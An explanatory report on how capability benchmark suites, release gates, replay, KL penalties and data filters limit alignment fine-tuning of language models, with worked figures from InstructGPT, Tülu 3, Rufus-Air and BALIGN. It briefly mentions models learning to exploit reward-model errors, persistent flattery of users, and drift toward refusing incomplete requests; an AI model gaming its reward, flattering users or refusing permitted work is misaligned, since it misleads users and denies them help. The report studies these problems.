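# Using capability regression suites as constraints on alignment fine-tuning

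## What a capability regression suite is and how it limits alignment training

A capability regression suite is a fixed set of benchmarks that developers run on a language model before and after further training to check that the model has not lost abilities. The term comes from software engineering, where regression tests check whether new code has broken an old feature. Alignment fine-tuning is further training that changes how a model behaves, for instance so that it refuses to help with a crime or stops flattering its users. The suite limits this training because developers reject or repair a version whose scores on knowledge, reasoning or instruction following drop too far.

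Constraining training to preserve a model's abilities may also preserve some of its bad habits, because both are stored in the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

### From pretraining to preference training

In pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most of its knowledge comes from this stage, but the resulting model is a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely,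 as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues argued in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations to narrow the gap. People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and training raises the probability the model assigns to each successive token of those answers.

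Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between answers instead. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to generate answers with higher scores from the reward model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write out the loss that training minimizes. Let $g(y)$ be the rise in the log-probability of an answer $y$ since training began:

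$$g(y) = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p_0(y\mid x).$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))\big)\right].$$

Here $p$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $p_0$ those of a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, whether the first probability rises or the second falls. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a four-billion-parameter model with a variant of DPO and found that more than 96% of this relative gain came from lowering the probability of rejected answers.

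RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference training. According to Lambert, preference training is now usually combined with SFT and with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

*RL's Razor* (2025) describes catastrophic forgetting as the tendency of models to lose earlier capabilities when they train on new tasks. When alignment fine-tuning causes this loss, the drop in capability scores is called the alignment tax.

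Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether aligning a model makes it less capable and found little evidence that it does. They steered models with a long prompt of polite, helpful conversations. On two Python coding tests, the prompt lowered the scores of the small models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, though, and the researchers cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce capability. Ouyang and colleagues did change the parameters, and their model scored lower than the original GPT-3 on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation.

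The alignment tax persists in newer models. Kim and colleagues (2026) still describe it as a frequent result of training on human preferences, and they list mathematics, code, reasoning, instruction following and general knowledge among the abilities at risk.

The loss is often uneven across capabilities. Yuan's model lost 0.55 points at extracting fields from financial filings, 3.52 points at writing tool calls, and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that after an 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 was trained on legal data, its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%, while its performance on harder knowledge questions (+0.4%) and instruction following (+0.7%) barely changed.

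Researchers disagree about the cause. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, and they attribute this to training on answers the model itself generates. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this. With a lower learning rate (smaller parameter updates) and smaller batches, ordinary SFT improved a tool-use task by 1.03 points less but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier capabilities. If they are right, part of the capability loss that seems unavoidable comes from poorly chosen settings, and a protection deserves credit only for what it preserves beyond a well-tuned run.

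### What the benchmarks measure

Six benchmarks recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | Task | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | General knowledge, some reasoning |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Specialist knowledge and reasoning |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Arithmetic in several steps |
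| IFEval | Prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count | Instruction following |
| SimpleQA | Short questions with a single correct answer | Recall of facts |
| StrongReject | Requests for harmful help | Refusal, or how harmful the answers are |

The categories are loose, and similar benchmarks scored by counting correct answers can fall under different ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts MMLU and GPQA under truthfulness, whereas Thede and colleagues put MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, under knowledge and skills.

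StrongReject differs from the other tests because it measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which alignment fine-tuning normally aims to teach. But a developer may also want to preserve refusal behavior that the model already has. The suite that Joshi and colleagues use to measure retention includes two tests of safety behavior alongside coding and mathematics. A test of behavior can therefore be the goal of training in one project and a limit on it in another.

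### The constraint, and why developers approximate it

Write $\theta_0$ for the model's parameters before alignment fine-tuning and $\theta$ for the parameters after it. Let $A(\theta)$ measure how well the model shows the wanted behavior, let $s_k(\theta)$ be its score on benchmark $k$, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be the drop that the developer will tolerate on that benchmark. The developer's problem is then

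$$\max_{\theta}\; A(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_k(\theta) \ge s_k(\theta_0) - \varepsilon_k \;\text{ for every } k.$$

Joshi and colleagues set a single tolerance for the average across the whole suite, which is easier to satisfy because a gain on one benchmark can offset a loss on another. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each slice of the evaluation, as in the formula above.

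Choosing the tolerance takes judgment. Yuan chose five points, or 8 items out of 160, and acknowledges that no outside standard sets this number. The same tolerance can be strict on one benchmark and have no effect on another. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers only 1.90% of SimpleQA correctly before any safety training, so it could lose all of its correct answers and stay within five points.

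Training cannot easily enforce the constraint as written. At each step, gradient-based training calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. A benchmark score is a count of correct answers, and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves that count the same, so the score doesn't show which way to adjust them. Running a whole suite at every step would also take far too much computation. Sun and colleagues give both reasons for using a substitute. In practice, developers either test the model after training or constrain some other quantity during training.

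With a release gate, the developer runs the suite on the finished model and keeps the old one if a score has fallen too far. Benchmark scores are noisy, so the gate needs a rule for uncertain results, and Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of rule matters. If the true drop is 0.20, the tolerance 0.05 and the standard error 0.10, a gate that blocks only statistically significant harm will release the model about 56% of the time, while one that requires evidence that the drop is within the tolerance will release it less than 0.1% of the time. In a simulation with 32 slices, one of them just beyond its tolerance, the lenient rule released the harmful model in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%.

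A strict gate can reject every update. When Zhang and colleagues applied their procedure to real data, in a small experiment with images of digits, it returned the old model every time because the tests had too few examples to prove anything. A gate like that would also preserve any faults in the old model's behavior.

Developers use several kinds of substitutes during training. Replay mixes general or earlier training data into the new data. A KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the starting version. Weight averaging interpolates between the parameters from before and after training, $(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would disturb performance on a sample of general data.

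None of these directly controls the benchmark scores, and how well each one preserves them varies. *RL's Razor* gives the KL penalty decent support, reporting that the divergence between the old and new models' outputs, measured on the new task, accurately predicts how much a model forgets. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) treats output divergence as an incomplete predictor, and reports that SFT disrupted more of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's internal circuits than reinforcement learning did. The evidence for weight averaging is also mixed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists it among the known remedies, but merging two models failed to reduce forgetting in the case it tested.

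### Shielding and the retained share

A KL penalty applies to a shift away from flattery just as it does to a shift away from correct algebra. Weight averaging pulls every parameter back toward its old value, regardless of what that parameter does. Thede and colleagues tried merging and LoRA (which trains a small set of added parameters) on models they were adapting to legal work. Stronger settings reduced forgetting, but they also reduced what the models learned about law. Legal skill is not a behavior in the sense that matters for alignment, but there is no obvious reason why these methods wouldn't also limit changes in behavior.

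Shielding is the case in which a capability protection also stops an unwanted behavior from being trained away. To say how much of the training survived, let $B$ be a behavioral score for which higher is better, and compare two runs that start from the same model, one with the protection and one without:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{B(\theta_{\text{protected}}) - B(\theta_0)}{B(\theta_{\text{unprotected}}) - B(\theta_0)}.$$

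Suppose a model flatters its users in 60 of 100 test conversations and scores 85 on GSM8K. Alignment fine-tuning without any protection reduces flattery to 20 conversations, an improvement of 40, but lowers the GSM8K score to 76. When the developer repeats the training with replay, the GSM8K score ends at 84, within a tolerance of two points, but flattery falls only to 50 conversations, an improvement of 10. Replay therefore prevents nearly all of the GSM8K loss but keeps only 10/40 of the behavioral improvement, a retained share of 0.25. If flattery had fallen to 24 conversations instead, the retained share would have been 36/40, or 0.9, and most developers would consider that a good tradeoff.

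The ratio means little when the unprotected run barely improved the behavior, because the denominator is close to zero and noise determines the result. Zhang and colleagues use a similar ratio for capability gains, but compute it only in a simulation where they know the gain is positive. The retained share also doesn't measure capabilities. A protection that does nothing has a retained share of 1, so the ratio should be reported alongside the benchmark scores.

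### Three ways an unwanted behavior can survive

If a model passes its capability check but still flatters users after alignment fine-tuning, the check did not necessarily shield the flattery from training. There are three possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

One possible explanation is that the alignment training would have removed the behavior, but the method used to protect capabilities undid the change. Replayed examples may have taught the behavior again, or averaging may have moved the parameters back toward the version that had it. In that case, the developer needs a gentler or more selective method.

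A benchmark can also reward the behavior that alignment training is meant to remove. On a multiple-choice test that counts only correct answers, guessing scores better on average than answering "I don't know". A model that has learned to admit uncertainty will therefore score lower even if it knows as much as before, and a gate will reject it. The scoring has to change, because a more lenient gate would still leave the test rewarding guesses.

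The remaining possibility is that the suite does not measure the behavior. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU can look the same whether or not a model flatters people, so both versions pass the gate. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar point about abilities, noting that a retention test protects only the skills it covers and that damage to others may go unnoticed. In this case the suite may have had no influence on the behavior, and the developer needs to test the behavior directly because loosening the suite would not help.

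Showing that a protection preserved a capability therefore requires a comparison run with the same starting model, data and settings but without the protection. All eight main training runs in Yuan's study included an extra term in the loss function that kept the preferred answers likely, yet performance at sorting queries still fell by 30 points. Because no run left the term out, Yuan declines to attribute the drop to any one part of the training. A comparison run is also needed when a behavior survives protected training, since the training may have been too weak to remove it even without the protection.

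## How post-training recipes use benchmark suites: release gates and data filtering

Developers rarely publish enough about post-training (everything that follows pretraining) to show which scores they used to choose which version of a model to keep. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The Amazon team trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air-Base in eight stages and, for most of them, reports both the scores it wanted to raise and some it wanted to keep from falling.

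### The eight stages of Rufus-Air

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about nine million examples comes first, and six stages of reinforcement learning (RL) then train separate skills. RL from human feedback (RLHF) comes last to give the model less time to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Chang and colleagues point out that this order does not protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same parameters. They therefore compare each stage with the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) it started from, except for SFT, which they compare with GLM-4.5-Air, the vendor's own post-trained release. The table gives the changes in points.

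| Stage | Change on the benchmarks it aimed to raise | Change on other benchmarks checked |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | IFEval +5.3, IFBench +24.2, AIME 2025 +6.6, AIME 2026 +3.5, GPQA −5.7 | None |
| Reasoning RL | GPQA +5.3 | AIME 2025 −2.8, AIME 2026 −2.6 |
| Coding RL | LiveCodeBench +7.3 | None |
| Instruction-following RL | IFEval +4.0, IFBench +14.0, Multi-challenge +24.7, AdvancedIF +17.4 | GPQA +3.2, AIME 2025 −1.2 |
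| General agent (tool use) | MCP-Atlas +7.8, Tau2-Retail +9.8 | AIME 2026 +0.5, IFEval +1.4, GPQA +3.0, LiveCodeBench +2.2 |
| Coding agent | Terminal-Bench +1.4, SWE-bench Verified +2.2 | AIME 2026 −0.2, IFEval −0.5, LiveCodeBench +2.3 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp +3.0, Seal-0 +5.4, HLE-Verified +3.4 | None |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard v2: hard prompts +6.0, creative writing +14.4 | IFBench +0.7, AIME 2024 −1.3, AIME 2025 unchanged |

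AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. In the reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues tuned the training to raise GPQA scores and used AIME as a guardrail, accepting only drops within the evaluation's noise. Scores on both years of AIME problems they tested then fell by almost three points. They accepted this because one problem is worth 3.3 points and two evaluations of the same checkpoint on the 2025 problems had differed by 4.6 points.

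The guardrails change from stage to stage, and no fixed set of benchmarks covers all eight stages, so this arrangement is looser than a capability regression suite and leaves gaps. The reported results for the coding stage cover only coding, but the next stage's results show that the checkpoint from the coding stage scores 67.9 on GPQA, 5.6 points below the score after the reasoning stage. The finished model scores 75.6, so the loss was either temporary or partly noise.

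Comparing each stage only with the one before it can also hide a slow decline. If a developer tolerates a one-point drop at each of the seven stages after SFT, the final model can be seven points worse without failing any check. *TAME* (2026) reports this kind of decline in an experiment that repeatedly edited a model's prompt instead of its parameters. Without a fixed comparison to the starting point, the score in at least one category of questions fell more than 20 points below its initial value. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that their statistical guarantee covers a single release, and that every further release uses up more of the tolerance.

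Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints differently at each stage. From SFT, they took one about halfway through the run because benchmark scores had stopped improving. From the coding stage, they took the step with the highest LiveCodeBench score, and from the instruction-following stage, the last step. They released iteration 29 of the RLHF run. They give no rule for stopping there in their description of that run, so the choice looks more like informed judgment than a release gate with a threshold.

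### What the HH-RLHF filter removed

Before the RLHF stage, the recipe did not explicitly evaluate final answers for harmful content. Chang and colleagues wanted RLHF to make answers concise, helpful and harmless, and considered three public sources of prompts. One was HH-RLHF, a large collection of human comparisons between answers, made to train helpful and harmless assistants.

Chang and colleagues report that training on all the HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following, but they give no scores for that run. To address this, they dropped every example with a missing, empty or otherwise degenerate response, which cut the set by about a third, from 112,052 examples to 75,815.

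It isn't obvious why the filter should help, because it inspects recorded responses and the RLHF stage uses only the prompts. The model writes its own answers, which an open reward model scores. Prompts with broken responses may themselves be malformed, but Chang and colleagues don't test this.

The filter's criterion concerns the form of the responses, and nothing suggests that it targeted prompts about harm. But the published counts don't separate helpfulness prompts from harmlessness prompts, so it is unclear whether the filter removed more of one kind. Harmlessness scores after training would help settle whether this mattered, but the main comparison has none. Its 20 results for the finished model cover instruction following, open-ended answers, reasoning, tool use, search and coding. In the instruction-following stage, Chang and colleagues had also reduced the number of conversations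 in which the right response was to decline, to keep the model from refusing too often. None of the 20 results measures whether the model became more willing to help with harmful requests, and without such a score nobody can calculate a retained share.

### Development and unseen benchmarks in Tülu 3

A developer who repeatedly checks the same benchmarks will tend to pick data and settings that happen to suit those benchmarks. In another experiment, *TAME* found that a small test set overstated the improvement when the procedure kept reusing it.

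Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, guarded against overfitting to their benchmarks by splitting the suite in two. Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The researchers used one set of benchmarks during development, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. The second set had a counterpart for nearly every skill, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge and a new variant of IFEval for instruction following. They did not look at scores on this second set while developing the models, so they could use those scores to measure how far their choices had overfitted to the development set.

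Safety is the only skill without an unseen test. The development suite includes a safety score averaged over six benchmarks, but nothing else in the suite would reveal whether a recipe had overfitted to those six.

The results for the largest model (405 billion parameters) also show why a gate should not rely on an overall average. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the average of all the development benchmarks rose from 77.5 to 79.6, while the safety score fell from 87.7 to 85.5. A gate on that average would have passed the DPO checkpoint, even though the average included safety.

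Later recipes reuse data from this line of work, which makes it harder to keep a benchmark unseen during training. For example, Rufus-Air's coding stage includes 3,109 problems from Dolci, a collection released with the institute's later Olmo 3 models. Chang and colleagues searched their data for text overlapping with their benchmarks and removed 4,187 examples from the SFT set, but they acknowledge that such searches cannot rule out all leakage.

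### BALIGN: dropping risky preference pairs

BALIGN (Kim et al., August 2026) removes sound examples if training on them seems likely to damage capabilities or teach the model little, whereas the Rufus-Air filter removed examples that looked broken. BALIGN gives every preference pair a three-part risk score.

The most important part for this report's question is the reference margin. It measures how strongly the model already favors the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$ before training, per token:

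$$m = \frac{\log p_0(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log p_0(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The risk rises with the size of the margin in either direction:

$$r_m = \alpha\max(0,-m) + (1-\alpha)\max(0,m).$$

Kim and colleagues argue that the model learns little from a pair with a large positive margin, because it already has the right preference, yet training on the pair still changes the parameters. A pair with a large negative margin requires a large parameter change to overturn what the model has learned.

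Another part of the score, $r_d$, grows with the difference in length between the two answers. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens, so a large length difference can produce a large update that has little to do with quality. The remaining part, $r_s$, measures how similar the pair's vocabulary is to that of general capability data. BALIGN rescales each part from 0 to 1, computes $r_m + r_d + \lambda r_s$, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals.

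To check each part, Kim and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF into five equal groups by that part alone and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. They measured capability as the average of MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge (science questions), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K. When they sorted by reference margin, the capability loss rose from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group to 3.48 in the highest. Vocabulary similarity hardly affected the capability loss, but alignment improved by only 1.67 points in the most similar group, compared with 3.80 in the least similar.

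The main experiment compares BALIGN with training on all the pairs and with training on a random 5% of them. Each cell in the middle columns gives the capability loss, then the alignment gain, both in points. The alignment gain is the increase in preference accuracy, the share of unseen test pairs where the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The retained shares are calculated from these figures, with the run on all the pairs as the unprotected run.

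| Model and goal | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% | Retained share, random | Retained share, BALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.84 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 | 0.43 | 1.04 |

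By these measures BALIGN met both goals: it lost less capability than full training and gained at least as much alignment. But much of the capability protection comes from training less. With 5% of the data, the model gets about 50 parameter updates instead of about 1,000, and the random sample avoids well over half of the capability loss that BALIGN avoids. For Llama and harmlessness, BALIGN's average capability score is only 0.15 points higher than the random sample's, roughly the effect of one HumanEval problem. BALIGN has a clearer advantage in alignment, where random selection lost between 16% and 57% of the gain.

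### Are the dropped pairs the ones that matter?

A large negative margin means that the model strongly favors the answer that people rejected. A developer who wants to remove an entrenched habit seems to need exactly those pairs. If a model consistently flatters its users, a pair in which people preferred an honest answer to a flattering one will probably have a large negative margin, and BALIGN will tend to drop it. The filter could therefore keep training from correcting the flattery.

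BALIGN's settings reduce this risk somewhat. For Llama, $\alpha$ is 0.25, so a positive margin counts three times as heavily as a negative one of the same size. For Qwen, the ratio is almost six. Training on the selected pairs also changed some of Llama's initial preferences. Before harmlessness training, Llama ranked the preferred answer higher in 45.25% of the 2,312 test pairs. BALIGN raised this to 56.07%, so at least 250 pairs changed from incorrectly to correctly ranked.

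However, those 250 pairs may all have had margins close to zero, while the hardest pairs stayed wrong. Kim and colleagues report one accuracy for all the test pairs and don't break it down by initial margin. Their five-group experiment doesn't settle this either, because its highest-risk group can contain both pairs with large positive margins and pairs with very large negative ones, and the results don't separate them. The retained share could therefore be above 1 for the whole test set but near zero on the hardest pairs.

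Preference accuracy is also a weak test of behavior. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to two prewritten answers, and a model can rank an honest answer above a flattering one and still write a flattering answer. A proper test would compare BALIGN with full training within each range of initial margins and examine the answers the trained models generate.

### What ordinary suites miss

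Kim and colleagues' five capability benchmarks are typical of the field, but a model's scores on all of them can stay steady while its behavior changes in ways that users would notice. Thede and colleagues designed CapTrack, their suite from March 2026, to detect such changes. It has about 14,500 examples from 30 benchmarks and separately measures what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They applied it to seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after legal and medical training.

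Some of the largest changes were in default behavior. After SFT on legal data, the verbosity score fell by 39.3% for the Gemma models and 35.8% for the Llama models, but only 3.4% for the Qwen models. Gemma's rate of compliance with incomplete requests fell by 54.9% because the models increasingly refused. Under matched training conditions, DPO caused much less drift than SFT, with an average decline of 2.71% compared with 12.66%. But DPO made the Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests while largely preserving their knowledge, so a gate that tested only knowledge would miss the change.

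Thede and colleagues caution that drift is not always harmful. A developer may want shorter answers, for example. A release gate that tests default behaviors would therefore reject some models for changes that alignment fine-tuning was supposed to make. The developer has to decide beforehand which defaults should change and leave those out of the constraint.

A capability benchmark can miss changes even in the abilities it covers. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves that if a benchmark has no questions in some range of difficulty, no statistical test on its results can detect a change confined to that range, however often the developer repeats the evaluation. For example, a suite of only easy problems can miss a loss of ability on hard ones.

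In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained four small models for honesty, helpfulness and other values. They found no large degradation on GSM8K or GPQA, but they add that two tests cannot establish that the models kept their general reasoning ability. They also warn about their average across five alignment benchmarks, which rose from 34.46 to 43.72 for Llama 3.2 3B while the model's IFEval score fell from 36.60 to 34.38.

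### Noise, tolerance and changed answers

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that a developer could have asked, so its score has a sampling error. If a model answers a share $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a widely used 198-question subset of GPQA, and about 0.4 points on MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions. For one year of AIME at 90% accuracy, it is 5.5 points. A two-point drop is therefore less than one standard error on GPQA Diamond but about five on MMLU. Averaging several runs reduces the noise from randomly sampling the model's answers, but not the error from testing on only 198 questions.

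Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that comparing two models on the same questions gives a more precise result. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the old model answers correctly and $c$ the number that only the new model does. The drop in accuracy is $(b-c)/N$, so questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect it. If the models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{f/N}$, where $f$ is the share of questions that exactly one model answers correctly. With $f$ at 10%, the standard error on GPQA Diamond is 2.2 points, compared with 4.6 if the developer treats the two scores as independent. Using a test based on $b$ and $c$, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of only 0.79 points in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B.

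Even with the better test, finding no significant drop doesn't show that any drop is small. Suppose that after alignment fine-tuning, a model gets 14 GPQA Diamond questions wrong that it used to get right, and gets 6 right that it used to get wrong. Its score falls by 8 questions, or 4.0 percentage points. If each of the 20 changes were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, at least 14 would be losses about 5.8% of the time, so the drop is not significant at the usual 5% level.

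Suppose the developer had set a tolerance of two points. The estimated drop is four points, and the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 7.7 points. The test didn't prove harm, but it also didn't show that any harm was within the tolerance, which would require the entire interval to lie below two points.

GPQA Diamond is too small for a two-point tolerance. With $f$ at 10%, even identical scores before and after training would rule out only drops larger than about 3.7 points. If training had not changed the model's underlying accuracy, the developer would need about 1,550 questions for an 80% chance of confirming that any drop was smaller than two points.

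*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which examined language models that grade essays, shows the same distinction. When developers updated the grading models, the agreement scores clearly changed in four of five cases. In the fifth, the interval for the change ran from −0.013 to +0.030. Because the interval included zero, the data did not show a change, but the result also failed the study's test for equivalence. Such updates can also affect regression suites. Arena-Hard v2 uses a language model as its judge, so a new version of the judge could shift the scores of a model that has not changed.

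An unchanged average can also hide changed answers. If a new model loses 20 questions on GPQA Diamond and gains 20 others, its score stays the same although 40 of its 198 results are different. If most of the losses are in chemistry, the new model is worse for chemists. But changed answers don't necessarily indicate damage, since Kübler and colleagues note that the same model can answer differently on different hardware, even with random sampling turned off. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) found that the share of changed outputs does not rank updates by the harm they do. One update changed 15% of outputs and lowered accuracy by 14 points, so nearly all of its changes were for the worse. A developer therefore needs to count losses and gains separately for each subject and compare them with the changes that appear when the old model is retested.

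## InstructGPT: replaying pretraining data during preference training

Unlike a release gate, replay protects capabilities during training. Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The models and benchmarks are several generations old, but the published results cover the same preference training with and without replay at three model sizes, and include scores for truthfulness, toxicity and bias.

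### The training objective

Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Let $p$ be the model in training and $p_0$ a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The algorithm adjusts $p$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\log p(z)\right].$$

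The reward $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the answer $y$ that the model writes to a customer's prompt $x$.

The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. Its logarithm, averaged over the model's answers, equals the KL divergence between the model and the frozen copy. The penalty was meant to keep the model from exploiting the reward model's errors, and $\beta$ was 0.02.

The term with $\gamma$ is the replay term. It grows when the model assigns a higher probability to a text $z$ from $D$, GPT-3's pretraining data. $\gamma$ was 27.8. Training used eight pretraining examples for each of the 256,000 answers the model wrote, or about two million in total, which doubled the training time.

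Ouyang and colleagues call the version with replay PPO-ptx and the version with $\gamma = 0$ PPO. The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx. Both versions started from a model whose supervised fine-tuning included 10% pretraining data, so comparing them measures only the effect of replay during reinforcement learning.

### What replay recovered

Scores on four benchmarks fell clearly after PPO. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and DROP's often require counting or arithmetic. The fourth benchmark is French-to-English translation. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with either no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or several (few-shot). The last column is the share of the drop after PPO that replay recovered, calculated from the other three.

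| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% |
| HellaSwag | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |
| SQuADv2 | Zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| SQuADv2 | Few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP | Zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| DROP | Few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
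| Translation | Zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
| Translation | Few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |

Replay raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and recovered most of the loss on translation. Ouyang and colleagues list DROP, SQuADv2 and translation as the benchmarks where PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3, although at this size it trailed on SQuADv2 only in the zero-shot test.

Replay helped least on zero-shot DROP. A separate model that had only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.79 on that test, so most of the loss probably came from fine-tuning on the demonstrations, before reinforcement learning began.

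The protection also weakened with longer training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their smallest model (1.3 billion parameters) for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's but drifted slightly below them, even with replay.

These gains came with little loss in the behavior that the training targeted. Contractors liked the answers of PPO and PPO-ptx about equally, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The retained share for overall preference was therefore close to 1.

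### Why a larger KL penalty did worse

Ouyang and colleagues tried raising $\beta$, which is simpler than replaying two million texts. They tested this on the smallest model without replay ($\gamma = 0$), using the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at $\beta = 2$, a hundred times the usual value, DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. By contrast, a replay coefficient of 20 or more restored both benchmarks with little loss of reward.

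The formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty helps explain the fall in reward. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of objective, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

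$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$. It is never negative and equals zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

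Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers before training, and the reward is lower by 1 when it does. At the optimum, the rate of flattery is

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-1/\beta}}{0.2\,e^{-1/\beta} + 0.8}.$$

The table gives the result for two values of $\beta$, along with what happens if the reward ignores flattery or favors it.

| Effect of flattery on the reward | Rate at $\beta = 0.5$ | Rate at $\beta = 2$ |
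|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 | 3% | 13% |
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Raises it by 1 | 65% | 29% |

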